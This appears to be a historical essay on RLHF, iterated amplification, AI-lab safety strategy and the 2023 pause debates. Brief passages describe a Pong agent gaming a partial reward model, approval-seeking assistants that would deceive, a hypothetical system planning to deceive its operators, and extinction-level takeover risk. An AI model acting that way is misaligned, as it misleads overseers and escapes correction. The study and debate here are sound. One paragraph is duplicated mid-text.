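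People sometimes click on the wrong clip even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person had answered at random, which lowers a prediction of 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

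| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backflips by a simulated hopping robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings, after less than an hour of feedback |
| Eight standard tasks with simulated robots | 700 for each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 for each | Clear progress on most games, and as good as the true reward or better on some |

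The backflip was the most striking result because no programmer had written a reward for it. The standard tasks already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to score it. At the American minimum wage, the labour for 5,000 comparisons cost only about $36, and the computing cost about $25. The results with human feedback come from a single training run for each task, so luck may have affected some of them.

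Learning from human feedback sometimes beat learning from the true score. In the driving game Enduro, an agent rarely passes another car by accident, so the score gives it little to learn from, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one. In Q\*bert, however, the agent trained on human feedback never got beyond the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept the same rally going endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent pursued that part, which resembled the problem that had first worried safety researchers. Collecting more comparisons as the agent changed helped prevent this, because people could see the strange behaviour and mark it down. This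 remedy requires people to recognise bad behaviour, which is easy in a two-second clip of Pong.

### Christiano's larger plan and Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023) why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge the consequences of its actions and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble and perhaps fail completely, because people might be unable to tell what an action would lead to, and an AI could behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He saw RLHF as a first step, with later methods needed to deal with those problems. He warned against assuming that any progress on RLHF was progress on alignment.

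The next step he had in mind was iterated amplification, a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Suppose a person has to judge a long technical argument and has only a weak AI assistant. The person could divide the argument into small steps and give each step to a separate copy of the assistant, then combine the answers. The person and the copies together can do more than either could alone. Researchers then train a new assistant to produce quickly what the whole team produced slowly, and the person starts again with copies of the new assistant. If A(*n*) is the assistant after *n* rounds and H is the person,

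A(*n* + 1) = Distil(Amplify(H, A(*n*)))

"Amplify" means forming the team, and "distil" means training one model to replace the team. Christiano hoped to preserve alignment in each round, so that nobody would have to align a very powerful system from scratch. The supervising team would always be a little more capable than the assistant it was training.

Yudkowsky objected in a 2018 summary on MIRI's website, which includes Christiano's replies. He thought the plan left too many details open. Whenever Christiano answered one objection, Yudkowsky thought the answer made another problem worse, and he could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works".

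The choice of training method is an example of the kind of conflict he meant. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but a learning system powerful enough to produce one might also produce something with goals of its own. Training an assistant to win a person's approval takes a less powerful system, but it may produce an assistant that seeks approval and will use deception to get it if it can.

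Small errors could also build up. If each round had a 99 per cent chance of preserving alignment and nobody could repair a failure, the chance that alignment survived 50 rounds would be only 61 per cent. Christiano's plan keeps a person involved in every round who might be able to make repairs, but only if that person can recognise a fault in a team that does too much work to check. Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky that the plan hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the copies.

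The success of RLHF didn't settle this dispute, because nobody doubted that people could train a system to do things they could judge. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that he knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and that neither went very far. He also points out that Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on imitation being safe, but that Christiano and his colleagues added reinforcement learning in their language model papers because it performed better.

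### From video games to InstructGPT

Alignment research became one of OpenAI's reasons for building larger models. Researchers who wanted an AI to learn human values needed it to handle tasks more complex than backflips, and language was the obvious choice. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving recalled that the team struggled for a while to make language models obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

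OpenAI's safety researchers didn't all agree with aggressive scaling. In his history of DeepMind, Mallaby names Christiano, Amodei and Irving among those who favoured it, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2. By Ngo's account, Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company. A critic can still object that his work made larger models more useful, but it was largely other people who decided to build them.

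Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The project belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, and Christiano, Leike and Schulman were co-authors. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of further writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

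The training had three stages:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 requests.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of 33,000 requests. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on the pairs with the formula from 2017.
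3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model to earn a higher predicted reward on 31,000 requests, less a penalty for drifting away from its starting point.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people have ranked. For an answer *y* to a request *x*, the model earns

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

where *r* is the predicted reward, π is the probability that the new model gives this answer and π₀ is the probability that the supervised model would have given it. If the new model gives an answer eight times as often as the old one did, the penalty is about 2.1β. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

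In 85 per cent of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. On tasks where the answer should use only facts from the request, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It was also about a quarter less likely than GPT-3 to write something toxic when asked to be respectful, but much more toxic when asked to be toxic. It usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Contractors had put helpfulness first during training, so this behaviour was to be expected.

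The model also picked up unintended habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

The two training runs for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues presented this as good news for safety, because developers are unlikely to adopt an alignment technique that makes their systems expensive or less capable. They also wrote that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. Both results would have appealed just as much to a company that only wanted a cheap way to improve its product.

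### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

ChatGPT also drew on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. Schulman was working on it by 2021, and Ngo remembers him arguing that it was an alignment project because a model that can look things up should be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. In a reply to *What just happened?*, a member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team recalled telling everyone involved that this was not a good reason to expect the work to help. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone who was on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

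OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it grew faster than any earlier product. By then, safety researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic had built similar chatbots. Hassabis said he had thought DeepMind's version wouldn't work, because reinforcement learning seemed too easy. But "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot", he said.

Christiano disagreed. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only by supervised learning on good conversations, and that earlier chatbots had disappointed people mainly because their underlying models were much weaker. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had almost certainly collected supervised data as well, as it had for InstructGPT. He thought OpenAI also used RLHF because supervised fine-tuning is worse.

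Ngo's main evidence against Christiano is a result from InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ngo quotes this result, adds in brackets that OpenAI had trained the larger model with supervised fine-tuning, and cites a chart. If that were true, the benefit of RLHF over supervised learning would have outweighed a more than hundredfold difference in size.

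But the model that lost was plain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that the small model also won when GPT-3's instructions included worked examples. They don't report that it beat the supervised 175-billion-parameter model, which their chart uses as the baseline for all the others. InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, so its win over plain GPT-3 reflects both. The result therefore doesn't refute Christiano's claim that supervised learning would have been nearly enough.

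Comparing models of the same size is a better test, and here Habryka was right that supervised fine-tuning is worse than RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with worked examples, then the supervised model, and liked the RLHF model, InstructGPT, best. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size 73 per cent of the time, so "very similar" probably understates the difference. These ratings can't show whether a chatbot trained only with supervised fine-tuning would still have caused a sensation in November 2022.

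Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, raised a separate doubt with Ngo, that InstructGPT had probably learned to please its own labellers in particular because it was trained on their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues had checked for this by hiring labellers who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But the new labellers came from the same suppliers and may have shared the first group's tastes. Ngo conceded that such overfitting could reduce the hundredfold figure considerably. He still found it suspicious that Christiano had co-written a paper reporting such a large effect and then left it out of his analysis of RLHF's impact. By Ngo's account, the first version of that analysis didn't mention ChatGPT.

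He also cites Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine Bing, which he says had no RLHF training and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". This is weak evidence by itself, since Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways and many people used it anyway.

### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano's defence also relied on the claim that others would have developed RLHF once it was useful. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* who had done early work on the method agreed. The commenter argued that Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, so he would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". If RLHF had not caught on, the commenter thought, the most likely reason would have been that a cruder method worked just as well.

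The commenter worried more about a different argument, that most of the research meant to follow RLHF hadn't worked well on GPT-3. If so, Christiano and his colleagues may have gained little by starting early, because making RLHF available three years sooner speeds up alignment only if researchers can use those years to build on it.

Ngo responds to the claim that someone else would have done it by pointing out that the other people were also safety researchers. Schulman had co-written "Concrete Problems", Irving led work on DeepMind's chatbot, and Anthropic's founders built their own. Each could truthfully say that the others would go ahead anyway, but this doesn't show that their work as a group made no difference. The defence is therefore much stronger for Christiano alone than for all the safety-minded researchers at the three labs together. If all of them had refused, other engineers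 would probably have found the method eventually, but nobody knows how long that would have taken.

Habryka thought the effect on investment mattered most. He called ChatGPT by far the most successful AI product yet, with the largest such effect, and didn't think it was crazy to attribute $10 billion of investment to it. When Christiano asked how much he thought people were investing in AI in 2023, Habryka guessed between $200 billion and $500 billion, including about $100 billion in new companies and organisations. The $10 billion would then be 2 to 5 per cent of the total, or a tenth of the investment in new companies and organisations. That is a lot for one product but a modest increase for the field, and RLHF would be responsible for only part of it. The estimate also leaves out any investment that ChatGPT inspired in later years.

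### The overhang argument

Christiano thought that even if RLHF did speed up AI progress, avoiding it might have made matters worse by leaving an overhang of unused potential. He argued that without RLHF, people would underestimate what AI systems could do, so progress would be slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. He said it was significantly better for the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion.

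A more expensive first system might be safer. Suppose governments and companies could raise $100 billion for a training run if convinced it was worth it. A lab that reached transformative AI with a $1 billion run could spend a hundred times as much on the next one. If the first run had cost $10 billion, the lab could spend only ten times as much on the next. Using up the easy improvements early would leave less room for a jump at the most dangerous moment. Some of OpenAI's defenders had made a similar argument about GPT-3 in 2020.

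Ngo thinks this reasoning can justify almost anything. People choose the part of AI progress they want to speed up and assume that something else will set the pace. In *What just happened?*, he calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limiting factor is always whatever safety researchers haven't started working on. He remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would help relieve an overhang of computing power. He later learned that Altman hoped to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would add more computing power.

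One reader replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Its proponents agreed that work on capabilities brings powerful AI sooner, but they claimed that AI would then pass through each level of ability more slowly, because the world would have fewer chips at that point. For example, if the first AI systems able to do AI research arrive when there is enough hardware to run 100,000 copies instead of a million, they will take longer to produce the next generation. Governments and safety researchers would then have more months to study nearly dangerous systems, and this reader thought those months were worth more than the same time earlier.

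The reply is sound only if the supply of chips doesn't depend on how impressive AI looks. The same reader acknowledged that powerful demonstrations can attract investment in hardware and so undermine the argument. ChatGPT seems to have attracted such investment. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of the growth in America's real GDP in the first nine months of 2025. Another reader answered that a rush to build chips would have begun whenever AI first became impressive, and would have been even steeper if it had begun later.

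Ngo also argued that many people who had worried about spare hardware now expected AI to improve its own software very quickly without needing more chips. If they are right, using up spare hardware did not remove the main source of a sudden jump. Sam Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, agreed that this made the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect". The reader who had defended them still argued that even software improvements alone would be slower with less hardware.

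Marks disagreed with Ngo about RLHF itself. He said that trying the simple method first was good science, because researchers who started with a more elaborate method, such as having AIs debate in front of a human judge, couldn't tell whether the debate had helped or only the human labels. He also expected nearly any progress on alignment to make AI more commercially valuable, since many faults that annoy customers are alignment faults. On this view, RLHF's commercial success doesn't show that it was a mistake. Critics would need to show that its harm outweighed its benefits, and Ngo says nobody can estimate that reliably.

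Another reader told Ngo that Yudkowsky had liked OpenAI's early RLHF work, which seemed to count against the idea that anyone thinking clearly would have seen the danger. According to a further reply, the work Yudkowsky had praised was a later paper about training models to write summaries. He was pleased that its researchers had realised that "this breaks down if you load it too much" and had measured how much. Ngo wrote that this moved him somewhat towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

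### Six months or seven years

Andrew Critch, a researcher who had once worked at MIRI, defended OpenAI in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). Two commenters gave very different estimates of how much OpenAI had sped up the arrival of something like ChatGPT. One guessed that it would have appeared 3 to 7 years later without OpenAI, reasoning that few organisations could have scaled GPT-2 up to GPT-3 or invested in RLHF, and that even fewer would have chosen to. The other thought Google and its competitors were probably only about six months away from releasing something similar.

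Counting from ChatGPT's release, the first estimate gives a date between late 2025 and late 2029, and the second gives one around the middle of 2023. But the two commenters were imagining different histories. By 2022 Google had its own very strong language model, PaLM, but it built PaLM after GPT-3 had already changed the field. Google could have been six months behind OpenAI at the end of 2022 and still have taken years longer if OpenAI had never existed.

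Anthropic's case complicates the shorter estimate. One of Ngo's readers had heard that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up the race, and Amodei has said the same in an interview. If OpenAI alone had stopped work in late 2022, at least one other lab would already have had a product to release. A long delay would therefore have been unlikely at that stage, unless Anthropic had kept waiting and Google had been equally cautious.

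Both estimates cover more than RLHF. The longer one also includes OpenAI's bet on large models, and the commenter didn't divide the total between the two. If RLHF accounted for between a tenth and a half of a five-year speed-up, its share would be between six months and two and a half years. Christiano thought better underlying models mattered more, which suggests a share towards the lower end.

An earlier ChatGPT also doesn't necessarily mean an earlier AGI. The commenter who guessed 3 to 7 years described two extreme cases. If only the price of computing power matters, AGI arrives when computers become cheap enough, and OpenAI's work just gives people earlier and weaker systems to study. If only ideas matter, every idea that arrives early brings AGI closer by the same amount, and safety researchers permanently lose that time. The commenter thought reality was closer to the second case,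 and so concluded that OpenAI had done more harm than good.

Both cases fit a simple model in which AGI needs ideas and computing power and arrives when the later of the two is ready. The table shows how many years sooner AGI arrives if OpenAI's work makes the ideas ready in year 10 rather than later.

| How much sooner the ideas arrive | Computing power ready in year 8 | Computing power ready in year 13 | Computing power ready in year 18 |
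|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 0 | 0 |
| 3 years | 3 years | 0 | 0 |
| 7 years | 7 years | 4 years | 0 |

If computing power is ready in year 13, a three-year speed-up does not bring AGI forward, because the ideas would have been ready by then without OpenAI. A seven-year speed-up brings AGI forward by four years, because without OpenAI the ideas would not have been ready until year 17. Someone can therefore think that OpenAI advanced ChatGPT by seven years but did little to hasten AGI, if computing power is far enough behind the ideas.

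The model treats the two dates as independent, but the boom that followed ChatGPT suggests they aren't. If the boom brought cheap computing power forward from year 18 to year 13, AGI would arrive five years sooner, even though the ideas had long been ready. Ideas can also partly substitute for computing power, because a better algorithm needs fewer chips. Both effects make OpenAI's work look more harmful than it does in the table.

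How much the lost years matter depends on what safety researchers would have done with them. The commenter who defended the longer estimate wanted those years for alignment research and also simply to live longer. The one who favoured six months thought that rapid releases had alarmed people into taking the risk seriously, and that people might have got used to slower progress without noticing the danger. A third commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* pointed out that language models had disproved some of the field's earlier assumptions, including that an advanced AI would have to behave like an agent pursuing a goal. Without such models, researchers might have spent much of an extra seven years on theories based on those mistaken assumptions.

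## Lab plans, the call for a pause and OpenAI's board crisis, 2022–2023

Months before ChatGPT appeared, MIRI's leaders had stopped expecting anyone to solve alignment in time. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in the title of a post that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and that Christiano's plans had no chance of working in practice. He thought humanity would almost certainly lose, so he suggested that people help it lose with more dignity.

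He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. Anyone who doubles the odds earns one point, whether the odds rise from 1:1,000 to 1:500 or from 1:2 to 1:1. People who thought survival very unlikely would therefore still have a reason to try to improve the odds.

The date left some readers unsure how much of this he meant. A colleague at MIRI explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title was a joke but the pessimism was sincere. MIRI's staff were not all equally pessimistic. Of the five MIRI researchers who answered a survey about AI risk a year earlier, three put the risk at 66 or 70 per cent and the other two at 96 and 98.

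The same colleague described how Soares's estimate had changed. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that Soares gave a 5 per cent chance that people would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after the Puerto Rico conference, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, and for a time put humanity's chances above 10 per cent. He lowered them again as the political situation worsened and he decided that some of the people who had impressed him understood less than he had thought. This account supports Yudkowsky's claim that a spirit of cooperation existed in early 2015 and later faded, though the colleague didn't say OpenAI was the cause.

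Yudkowsky's post also describes how a lab's safety team might fail. A researcher at DeepMind, using Chris Olah's methods for looking inside neural networks, finds signs that a system may be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what to do, and nobody knows. They can't be certain the warning is right, and competitors are close behind, so they carry on until the warning sign disappears. The safety team has found the problem, but it can't repair the system and has no authority to stop the project. Yudkowsky didn't think restraint at the most careful labs would be enough either. If DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he expected Facebook's AI lab to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

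### Whether to oppose the labs

Scott Alexander's readers often asked him why people who thought AI might end the world weren't fighting the companies building it. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Alexander (2022) asked them to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace as members of one "fossil fuel community" who went to the same parties. He thought AI safety worked much like this. People worried about safety had helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and effective altruists had provided much of Anthropic's early money.

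Alexander still favoured keeping the alliance. A campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to the ones that could be shamed, which he thought were these three. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook to build it in 2044 or China to build it in 2048. The labs also paid for good safety research and gave researchers access to their newest models. If the safety community attacked the labs, it might lose that access and make enemies of the ordinary AI researchers it hoped to recruit.

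Alexander had made up the dates, and admitted that a gap of thirty years might change the answer. The choice between 2040 and 2044 also depends on how much safer OpenAI would be than Facebook. Alexander expected OpenAI to try whatever alignment methods existed by then, even if that took extra time and money. Yudkowsky thought those methods would fail whoever used them. If he was right, OpenAI's greater care would make very little difference, and it would be better to have the four extra years.

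Alexander didn't account for one drawback of the alliance. Fear of alienating OpenAI had already led Ngo, for one, to suppress criticism. Alexander did notice that the alliance had produced no agreed strategy. When he asked people working on AI policy what the plan was, they said that somebody else was working on it or that it might be a secret.

That December, Katja Grace replied in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She found very little interest in slowing AI down among the people she knew, though she acknowledged that she saw only part of a large community, and she thought they were mistaken. She used Alexander's essay as her main example of the case against slowing down. In worrying about China, he treated AGI as a prize that each side wants to win. The fear of losing is much more reasonable if the first AGI would probably obey its makers than if it would kill them along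 with everyone else. In the second case, no government gains by finishing first, and the practical problem is to convince governments of that.

### An employee's partial defence

Also in August 2022, the OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, which tried to correct what he thought critics had got wrong. Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, reviewed his draft. Hilton began by agreeing with critics that OpenAI was trying to build AGI itself, that most of its staff had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk, and that most of its interpretability work had stopped when Olah and others left for Anthropic. By his rough count, 100 researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy.

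Hilton disputed the belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had gone to Anthropic. Of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. This count leaves out the interpretability researchers, the group that had suffered most from the split. He also rejected the idea that OpenAI's leaders dismissed existential risk, writing that Sutskever had recently begun spending half his time on safety.

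Hilton thought the disagreement was largely about facts. Compared with outside alignment researchers, OpenAI's leaders thought a slow takeoff was more likely, expected more from experiments on capable systems and worried more about malicious people building AGI. He expected them to change their minds if the evidence clearly went against their views. Asked to choose, he would probably have slowed OpenAI's capabilities work, though he was very unsure.

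His figure of 30 alignment researchers includes people who were making OpenAI's existing products behave better. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post from the following year, counts only about seven people, in a company of about 400, on the team studying how to align systems that people can no longer supervise. Its writer didn't blame OpenAI, which wanted to hire more of these researchers but could find few.

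 only about seven people on the team studying how to align systems that people can no longer supervise, in a company of about 400. Its writer didn't blame OpenAI, which wanted to hire more such people but could find few.

One of Hilton's readers asked why OpenAI, if it worried about a race, didn't act on its Charter promise at once and join forces with DeepMind. Another reader replied that DeepMind had to deal with managers at Google's parent company, who cared less about alignment, and that a merger wouldn't end the race anyway. The first reader then asked why anyone should expect this to be different later, when the promise was supposed to matter. Hilton's post doesn't answer this question, but it is a serious one, because every obstacle to a merger in 2022 would probably be larger once AGI was close and the companies were worth more.

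In a note added in March 2026, Hilton withdrew much of his defence, writing that many of his claims were no longer true of OpenAI and that he no longer held many of the opinions he had expressed. He also warned that OpenAI and its leaders tend to make misleading statements "designed to obscure the truth". His staff counts are still useful because he could see who worked on what, but his judgement of the leaders' sincerity is weaker evidence, since he relied partly on what they told their employees.

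### OpenAI's plan to use AI for alignment research

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote, came out on 24 August. They didn't expect to find a method that would work for AI of any ability. They hoped instead to align a system just capable enough to take over the search, in three steps:

1. Train AI systems with human feedback, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT.
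2. Train AI systems to help people judge work that is too long or difficult to judge alone.
3. Train AI systems to do alignment research, while people mostly review the results.

They already had some evidence for the second step. OpenAI had trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who read its criticisms found 50 per cent more flaws on average. The criticisms helped even with summaries that other people had deliberately written to look plausible but be wrong.

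The third step relies on alignment research being much easier to check than to produce. This is often true of mathematics, where a reader can follow a proof they could never have found. But a reviewer of alignment research may have to judge whether a method will still work on a system more capable than any that exists, which experiments on today's systems cannot fully settle. Leike and his co-authors also warned that models trained on human judgements might learn to tell people what they want to hear, which would be especially harmful in an assistant that works on AI safety.

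They also acknowledged that OpenAI was investing too little in interpretability and that lessons from InstructGPT might not apply if AI advanced suddenly. The most serious weakness was that even the least capable system that could help with alignment might be too dangerous to use unless it was already aligned. The plan would work only if AI became useful for alignment research before it became dangerous, and nobody knew whether it would.

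Leike had identified a further problem in a March 2022 post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*. Experimental alignment research takes much the same skills as other machine-learning research, so an AI assistant that can do alignment research may speed up capabilities research even more. If alignment needs 20 more years of work at human speed and dangerous AI needs ten, assistants that make both kinds of research four times as fast would cut these to five years and two and a half, and dangerous AI would still come first. In this example, alignment would finish first only if assistants sped it up more than twice as much as capabilities research. OpenAI's plan doesn't describe a way to ensure this.

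### MIRI's challenge to the other labs

At the start of December 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares publicly praised OpenAI for having a plan and publishing it. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up their view in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. The two men disagreed with the plan, which they described as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". But a written plan forces an organisation to put its main assumptions in one place, where its own staff and outsiders can find contradictions.

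They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, without anything that would help others build AGI. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed that individual researchers had plans but that the companies hadn't agreed on any of them. Bensinger had not checked this with the labs and said he hoped it was wrong.

MIRI also asked readers to criticise OpenAI's plan before Yudkowsky and Soares did, to find out whether the field could spot the flaws without them. One reader, who spent about two hours listing objections, summarised the plan as admitting that nobody knows how to solve alignment, building an AI to make people smarter, and then trying again. The reader thought OpenAI should publish predictions that could prove its assumptions wrong and decide in advance how it would change course if those predictions failed. The plan also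 required somebody to hold back the next model until researchers had aligned the current one, but the reader could find no procedure for that. Leike's team could propose a delay, but the company's managers would have to accept it.

When another reader asked for MIRI's own plan, someone on MIRI's side admitted that it had none for solving alignment. MIRI was looking for ideas with even "a tiny scrap of hope" and making sure they were funded. The respondent argued that organisations building AGI need a plan more than MIRI does, which is reasonable, since a critic can find faults in a plan without having a better one. The respondent recommended that labs aim for a "pivotal act": of the tasks that would end the period of acute danger, the one for which it would be easiest to align an AI. A reader objected that such an act would require excellent judgement, and that people advancing AI capabilities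 had shown poor judgement by doing so.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers thought Bensinger should have sent the labs a draft. A reply, apparently from a MIRI staff member, defended criticising AGI companies without asking them first. The writer added that creating DeepMind and OpenAI had been bad ideas, although founding an AGI organisation need not always be wrong. MIRI had published no criticism this direct when OpenAI launched. By 2022 the objection also covered DeepMind, though it is unclear how long the writer had held that view.

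### "Planning for AGI and beyond"

Altman published OpenAI's wider strategy, "Planning for AGI and beyond", on 24 February 2023. He wrote that OpenAI would act as if the risks were existential. He wanted the company to release gradually more powerful systems so that society could adapt and OpenAI could learn from experience. He also supported independent audits before releases and suggested that the leading labs might eventually need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for training.

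Altman had shown Soares a draft. Soares praised several passages, including the Charter promise and the cap on investors' profits, but he doubted that releasing weak systems would help with problems that people have only one chance to solve. He suspected that this argument was a rationalisation for continuing enjoyable work on capabilities. He also disagreed that safety and capabilities had to advance together. He thought alignment researchers would still have many years of useful work to do on existing systems if capabilities research stopped at once.

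Some of the wording changed in the final version, but Soares didn't think he had changed Altman's mind on anything important. He partly blamed his own tact, because he had mixed his objections with so much agreement that they may have seemed minor. Within weeks, he published his comments and added blunter ones, including that OpenAI was on track to get everyone killed. By comparison, he had taken almost six years to correct his public welcome to OpenAI.

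Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared Altman's statement to a promise by ExxonMobil to follow environmentalists' advice as soon as climate change became a real threat. He granted that the comparison was partly unfair, because each extra half-degree of warming does harm, while chatbots may be harmless until AI reaches some dangerous level. But he argued that chatbots still "burn timeline" by bringing that level closer. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected superintelligence in about 2043 a year earlier, but by early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, and he didn't try to calculate how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

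He also reconstructed the arguments he thought OpenAI's leaders might believe. One is that a careful lab with a two-year lead should wait to pause until just before AI becomes dangerous, so that researchers can spend those two years studying the systems that matter instead of chatbots. Another is that an early scare might persuade governments and companies to cooperate while there is still time. A third is a version of the overhang argument.

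Alexander doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. Other companies matched OpenAI's advances in language and image models within a few months, so he thought OpenAI's work had moved everyone forward. Alignment researchers told him they already had plenty to study. One thought speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. Alexander also thought that if OpenAI wanted people to adapt gradually, it should have released one system, waited until people had learned from it and then released the next. Instead, Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot less than three months after ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was about to follow.

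By 2023, Alexander had also changed his account of the past. He wrote that people worried about AI in the early 2010s had planned to let DeepMind work slowly and avoid hype, and that Musk "murdered that plan" by founding OpenAI. In December 2015, however, he had believed that several teams were already rushing ahead. His 2023 account may describe what some people hoped for, but it is weak evidence that anyone had a plan or that DeepMind had agreed to it.

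Even so, he recommended thanking OpenAI and holding it to its word. He asked the company to specify what would trigger the Charter promise, and set a reminder to check a year later whether anything had come of this.

### The pause letter and the call for a shutdown

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose one if the labs refused. Musk and Stuart Russell signed both this letter and FLI's 2015 letter, which didn't include a request to slow down.

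Yudkowsky didn't sign the new letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for TIME the same month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide shutdown and wrote that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would probably kill everyone on Earth.

| | FLI's open letter | Yudkowsky's article |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs, along with the large computer clusters that make them possible |
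| For how long | At least six months | Indefinitely |
| Who should act | Labs first, then governments if the labs refuse | Governments, with no exception for their own militaries |
| How to enforce it | Public verification | Tracking of AI chips and, as a last resort, airstrikes on illegal data centres |

The two proposals reflect different beliefs about how to use the time. FLI's signatories wanted labs and independent experts to spend the pause agreeing on shared safety rules, which they might at least begin in six months. Yudkowsky told an interviewer that spring that nobody would solve alignment in a few years. He hoped that people might first find ways to make themselves more intelligent, and he would have liked an exception for AI that worked only on biology and had not learned from internet text. A six-month pause would do little for that plan except show that people are able to stop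 at all.

A fair objection to a short pause was that labs could spend the six months buying chips and preparing larger training runs, then catch up quickly when the pause ended. This is the overhang problem again, and Yudkowsky's version avoided it only by covering chips too. But his version required governments to accept a risk of war to prevent a danger that most of them didn't yet believe in.

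The letter divided the beneficial-AI advocates. Russell and Jaan Tallinn signed it, as did some advocates who stayed in the labs, including Victoria Krakovna, who worked on safety at DeepMind. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei didn't sign, and no leading lab paused. In May all three signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, a position that required no change at their companies.

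Supporters of the labs could still claim that such statements helped the critics. In a later forum exchange, one supporter argued that campaigners owed much of their credibility to AI company leaders, whose warnings they regularly quoted. It is hard to claim that a few pessimists misled the public when the people building the technology say something similar. But if the warnings were right, the same executives were also bringing the danger closer.

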